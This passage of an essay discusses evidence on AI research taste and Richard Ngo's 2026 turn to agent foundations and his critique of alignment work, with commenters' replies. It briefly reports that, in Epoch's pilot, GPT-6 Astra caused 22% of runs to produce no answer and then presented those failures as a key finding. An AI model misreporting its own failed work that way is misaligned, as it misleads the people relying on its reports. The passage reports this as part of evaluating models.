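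The experts designed experiments and interpreted results without AI help, so the study doesn't compare an AI with a researcher who uses one. The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, which alignment research often lacks because nobody can look up whether a model has a hidden goal. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the tasks, its efficiency roughly halved, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

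Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in either the 540 model submissions they classified or the human submissions, so originality did not distinguish the two groups.

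Epoch AI, a research group, got much worse results when it tried models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round in November, which tested six models, including the two newest. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models still struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks.

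The two sets of results are compatible because TasteVal gave the model a number showing whether it had made progress, whereas at Epoch the model had to work out for itself what mattered. Alignment research is usually closer to the Epoch work.

Models look weaker at choosing problems, a skill that Ngo considers very important and that Jaffe and Sherburn did not test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Baig and colleagues wanted this measure because it may become necessary to automate safety research, a plan Ngo objects to. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with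 what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches.

Both studies judge models against human preferences or publications, so a model would lose marks for having a better idea than the researchers. The human standard is also unreliable. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed only about 53% of the time before discussing the proposals with one another, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% partly by keeping only pairs where one proposal scored much higher than the other. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on each model's score is about ten percentage points.

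For now, the evidence suggests that only some kinds of judgement are gaining value. Someone whose main strength is tuning a method against a clear score already competes with AI that is cheap and improving quickly. People who can tell that a striking result comes from a faulty setup, or that a question isn't worth asking, are in a better position, though probably not permanently.

Employers seem to take much the same view when hiring. When a reader of MATS's later findings asked how well the 2024 ones had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked, but that companies still wanted Iterators and increasingly wanted ones with extreme research taste, or a mixture of Iterator and Connector. This is more encouraging for conceptual work than anything employers said in 2024, but it offers little to a junior researcher who only writes essays. Ngo told such people to turn their ideas into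 code or theorems themselves, which they can now do much sooner because an agent can write the first version of the code.

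## Ngo's turn to agent foundations and his 2026 criticism of the field

Employers may want work that does little good or even causes harm. By 2026, Ngo believed that much of what the field calls alignment research was work of this kind. He had also moved to agent foundations, the formal study of goals and decisions, which MIRI is known for.

### From OpenAI to agent foundations

Ngo left OpenAI in 2024. In the comments on *What just happened?* (2026), his series of posts about the past decade in alignment, he says he deserves little credit for leaving, since the main cause was that Miles Brundage's team dissolved. He could have stayed, but with much less research freedom. He thinks he deserves more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, because he had less money and prestige then.

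Ngo took up agent foundations around the time he left OpenAI. He had been "fairly dismissive" of it during his first five years in AI safety, and he writes that he lacked a strong mathematical background when he began.

One result he admires illustrates the subject. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both then cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". The programs' code makes it provable that if P is provable, both cooperate. By the theorem, P is therefore provable,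 so both cooperate. Ngo thinks the result contains a deep insight, though he concedes that nobody has yet built on it in a way that makes this obvious.

Ngo had begun to distinguish science from engineering before the 2026 series. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), he wrote that engineering aims mainly to make things work and science mainly to understand how they work. He saw poor understanding of neural networks as a core barrier to aligning AGI and wanted the field to support principled research into deep learning. His distinction does not depend on job title, so a research scientist who tunes a training method until a score goes up is doing engineering in his sense.

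Ngo expressed his worry that the field might do harm in a talk to effective altruists in Boston shortly before the 2024 American election. He published the talk in March 2025. It divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the ideas. In the second, they founded organisations and funded research, hoping that a few huge successes would make up for many failures. By the third, the time of ChatGPT and government summits on AI safety, they were affecting the whole world. Ngo argued that they could no longer just aim for huge effects, because a failed attempt to shape AI regulation can do enormous damage, unlike a failed start-up, which only goes bust.

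Ngo used environmentalism as a warning, accusing it of causing climate change by blocking nuclear power, a claim he called deliberately provocative. He warned that AI safety could fail in similar ways, for instance by concentrating power over AI in a few hands, and he wanted more people to think about politics on this scale. Speeding up AI was just one of the possible harms he listed, but in 2026 he made it his main criticism.

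### Why he stopped promoting the field

Ngo planned the series as five posts and had published two by late August 2026. He starts by noting that alignment researchers are trying to have a predictably good effect on an event with no precedent. He argues that this would be hopelessly speculative if some scientific theories had not turned out to apply far beyond the cases that inspired them. Newton's and Darwin's theories did so because they replaced the old way of seeing a subject with new concepts. An engineering fix doesn't give the same assurance that it will apply to new cases. For example, a company that trains a model until it stops lying in tests, without knowing why the training worked, has little reason to expect the same result with a far more capable model.

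Ngo concludes that the effects of unscientific alignment work will mostly be side effects. As an example of the engineering attitude, he reports that a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him to judge the company's progress on alignment by using Claude and seeing how aligned it was.

The second post is about the side effects. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for scalable oversight (Irving's was debate). In practice they worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. At OpenAI this work led to InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Some alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, which could browse the internet, partly because they thought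 looking things up would make a model more honest. A researcher on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

*What just happened?* tells a similar story about the other two companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that was trained on human feedback and was important for the later Gemini models. Anthropic's first paper presented the company's work on a general assistant as a direct attack on the alignment problem. Ngo objects that the company was building the capable assistant to have something to align.

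Christiano has defended his part in this. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. He also argues that holding AI back creates an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that companies will later make all at once. Ngo replies that people in AI safety have used this argument to speed up nearly every input to AI progress, which leaves almost nothing to slow progress down later.

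A commenter thought Ngo had misread the argument. In the commenter's version, early work may bring powerful AI sooner, but companies will reach a dangerous level of AI with less hardware, so progress will be slower in the months that follow, which are the most valuable for safety work. This is a better argument than the one Ngo attacks, but it fails if impressive early models cause companies to build hardware faster, and the commenter granted that they might.

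Ngo accuses people who set out to advance alignment ahead of capabilities of doing the opposite and finding reasons to think they hadn't. He calls this pessimization, and thinks people prone to it should not have great power. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

The history gives stronger support to the claim that the two kinds of work became entangled than to the claim about motives. One commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and a severe critic of the AI companies, had praised an early paper on human feedback. Yudkowsky was mainly pleased that the researchers had measured where the method broke down. Still, Ngo said that learning of this praise moved him a bit towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet at the time. He also conceded that the comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 might greatly overstate the benefit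 of human feedback, since OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, the smaller model, to please the same raters who judged the comparison.

Ngo concludes that agent foundations is the only subfield that consistently aims at deep understanding, and so the only one he considers reliably good to promote in general. He finds the parts of mechanistic interpretability that could lead to a scientific revolution hard to separate from those that mainly advance capabilities. He no longer thinks people can defend promoting the alignment field broadly or deferring to its consensus about which research will help. *PSA*, a separate 2026 post, supports the narrower point that few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It lists the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, scattered people in universities or working independently, and a newly announced group called Sequent that probably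 qualifies. Anyone who wants to follow Ngo's advice therefore has very few employers to choose from.

### His new tests for choosing work

Ngo now considers research robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have high integrity. He is wary of any plan that depends on a small, well-timed push, such as speeding up AI a little now to make it safer later. He compares such plans to investing in a stock-market bubble and promising to sell before it bursts. Both are difficult because other people are making the same calculation.

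Ngo therefore advises people to choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves, because others may copy them or reach the same decision by the same reasoning. For example, an engineer offered a safety job at a company she considers reckless may accept if she thinks only about her own effect, since somebody less careful would otherwise get the job. Under Ngo's test, she also asks what would happen if everyone like her accepted, and sees that the company would benefit from their skills and good reputations.

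His next test is whether people publicly state their cruxes, the beliefs that would change their decision if proved false, and say so when one does prove false. Ngo argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed an intention that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, employees could have responded when it began to do so. Ngo has also corrected himself. He had criticised Amodei for not holding back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how models improve with size, but withdrew the claim after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

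Finally, people must sometimes give up money, prestige or power. Ngo's examples include Janus, an outside researcher who did not widely publicise that models do better when prompted to reason step by step, despite knowing this over a year before it became common. A commenter who had urged EleutherAI, an open research group, to keep quiet about it too was unsure that this had made any difference and might not do it again.

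While drafting a longer account of the field's failures, Ngo wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he could not in good conscience recommend working at Resolution, a research organisation. He admitted that he had failed to take incentives and power dynamics into account in Resolution's case.

### What has changed since 2023

| Subject | Ngo in 2023 | Ngo in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | A main direction | Expects most of it to help train current models but not to control much more capable ones |
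| Mechanistic interpretability | A main direction | Promising in part; its effects depend on who does it |
| Alignment theory | A main direction, though he expected the projects he listed to fail | Agent foundations is the only subfield reliably good to promote |
| Evaluations and threat modelling | Secondary directions | No separate verdict |
| Choosing by personal fit | The main test | Not discussed; the new tests concern understanding and integrity |
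| Learning to code and working with models | Necessary even for people who prefer theory | Not discussed as advice |

Ngo's clearest reversal is on scalable oversight. In 2023 he defended it by distinguishing what a model can recognise as faulty from what it can correctly explain. He now calls this distinction useful in some ways, but finds it hard to see how anyone could make it rigorous enough to predict the behaviour of superintelligent AI. He also thinks scalable oversight may be the next big bottleneck on capabilities, in which case removing that bottleneck would speed them up. He writes that debate remains the only approach of this kind with substantial theoretical results, though none has yet struck him as a significant insight. He has not tried to evaluate Irving's mathematical analysis of debate.

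His view of interpretability has changed less. He doesn't praise the average paper in the field, but he still praises the early work on circuits, the small groups of connected neurons that carry out a task inside a network. He also praises experiments by Owain Evans and research on grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. So he still supports experiments if they are meant to explain something.

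Ngo's advice to junior theorists is now unsettled. In 2023 he told them that conceptual work was useless until it led to code or theorems. Now he writes that new scientific concepts can come from philosophical or even mystical thinking, and that their quality is often hard to judge at the time. This may be true of great scientists, but it makes it much harder for beginners to tell whether they are making progress, and Ngo has not said what should replace the fast feedback he used to recommend. He had also listed exceptional mathematical ability among the requirements for alignment theory. His own move into the field suggests that this was too strict, although few beginners have his contacts or his savings from OpenAI.

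Ngo still seems to believe in mentors. He is supervising people through MATS, and suspects that pursuing power in earlier years kept him from getting the kind of mentorship he now has.

The first two posts don't mention the career advice. Ngo comes closest to retracting it in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026), where he says that he and various groups made a significant mistake by pushing the field to engage with the concepts of mainstream machine learning. He planned a third post, "Conforming to the ML Community", about the drawbacks of recruiting machine-learning researchers to alignment. Those drawbacks are relevant to his old suggestion that a beginner's best mentor might be a machine-learning researcher outside alignment, but he hasn't connected the two.

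### Doubts about the alternative

One commenter agreed that most current safety work is terrible but didn't see why agent foundations was any better. Intelligence may be too complicated for a theory like those in physics. If so, a theory simple enough to reason with would rest on assumptions that no real mind satisfies, and researchers would learn more by studying human intelligence. The result about the two cooperating programs illustrates the problem, because people and neural networks don't usually decide whom to trust by searching for proofs about each other's code.

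Ngo answered that physics looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, and life before Darwin. Since the best theories are simpler than almost anyone could have imagined, people cannot easily tell a messy subject from one they don't yet understand. He admitted that some fields have stayed messy. His answer gives a good reason not to give up on a theory of intelligence, but it doesn't show that such a theory is likely, or that it will come soon enough.

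Another commenter argued that theory often has to wait for engineering, citing thermodynamics, which came more than a century after the steam engine. Someone else pointed out that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat. Black was closer to an experimenter than to a modern theorist, so the example supports experimental science at least as much as it supports agent foundations.

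A researcher who had contributed the main idea behind the result on cooperating programs described agent foundations as "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, without much connection to the AI that companies are now building. Ngo hopes for a theory as powerful as expected utility theory, which changed how many people think about decisions, and believes that the leading researchers can see a path to one. He wants to use such a theory to align neural networks that companies have built without understanding them, rather than to build a new kind of AI, as MIRI once hoped to. He says that Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and a few others are making very important progress, but that the intuitions behind this view are hard to convey. An outsider deciding on a career therefore has to take much of his judgement on trust.

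Ngo has not fully answered the further objection that, if deep theories apply so widely, a deep theory of agents should help people build more capable AI as well as safer AI. One commenter suggested that the mathematics of expected utility had already done so by giving reinforcement learning a meaningful idea of reward. Ngo replied that he had intuitions about why agent foundations favours alignment, but called this "a deep gap" that he would need to bridge. Until he does, the criticism he makes of the pragmatists also applies to his preference for agent foundations.

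Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, disputed Ngo's picture of science. He argued that if researchers had skipped simple human feedback and gone straight to debate, and debate had worked, they could not have told whether the arguments between the AIs had helped or only the human judgements that both methods use. Marks also thinks that practical applications expose false insights, and that Ngo overrates people's ability to recognise real progress by argument alone. Ngo answered that asking only whether a method works yields very little information, and that researchers can learn many interesting things by studying debate without that goal. Both can be right about debate, since an experiment with a proper baseline can also be designed to explain the result.

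Marks agreed that if Christiano's policy had made things worse, he should change his own similar policy. But he wanted a fuller account of the benefits. Present models mostly don't cause havoc, and people can read much of their reasoning. He hopes to develop AI in steps, with each generation safe and capable enough to help make the next one safe. Ngo thought most of this good news was luck, and that nobody following this plan could measure how close they were to an AI takeover.

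Marks has an obvious interest in the value of his own team's work, but his career advice is closer to Ngo's than that interest might suggest. He thinks speeding up one's favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He prefers independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, the British and American government AI institutes, and safety teams at the companies.

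### Credit, money and power

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, agreed with much of the criticism but thought Ngo had underestimated the drawbacks of acting on it. In early 2023 his group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to reason before answering. They published nothing on this and continued working on theory. Kulveit wrote that nobody gives credit for steps not taken, and that the group had trouble keeping people and getting funding. Its funding has grown since the start of 2026, but he doesn't think this changes the general point.

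He added that the people the field admires for integrity have often worked at an AI company first. Daniel Kokotajlo won attention for his warnings after leaving OpenAI, but a more farsighted Kokotajlo who never joined would have had trouble getting noticed. Kulveit said this partly applied to Ngo as well. He also expects most people under such pressure to change their beliefs until the well-paid choice seems right, so he would rather improve the incentives than ask people to make sacrifices.

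Ngo accepted that his money and prestige from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends. He wants to reach the few people who can manage without the field's rewards, rather than reform the whole field. He expects small communities that give credit for restraint to achieve more in the long run, and cites the early rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky, as a precedent for a small group becoming influential quickly. This doesn't settle who would pay someone without savings.

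Other critics thought Ngo was giving up influence when it mattered most. One respondent argued that better norms among researchers will do little against investment on the present scale. Governments and insurers already have reasons to prevent catastrophes, the respondent said, and even a flawed regulator affects companies more than a well-reasoned blog post. On this view, safety needs people who can write enforceable rules and persuade politicians to adopt them, while researchers supply the ideas. Another commenter argued that since somebody will build powerful AI, it should be people who fear what it could do. If all of them resigned from AI companies, only people without that fear would remain. This argument uses Ngo's own test, which asks what would happen if many people made the same choice, to argue against him.

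Ngo replied that the field has been far too ready to believe people who say they care about the risk, and that the main problem is finding out who really acts on that concern. He considers the campaign to pause AI healthier than much of the professional field, but he can easily imagine politicians turning its demands into a law that lets only the president's favourite company advance. He is spending a reasonable amount of time trying to understand politics, but agent foundations will remain his main focus for the next year. He has said he will reconsider if he hasn't made significant progress by the end of that year.
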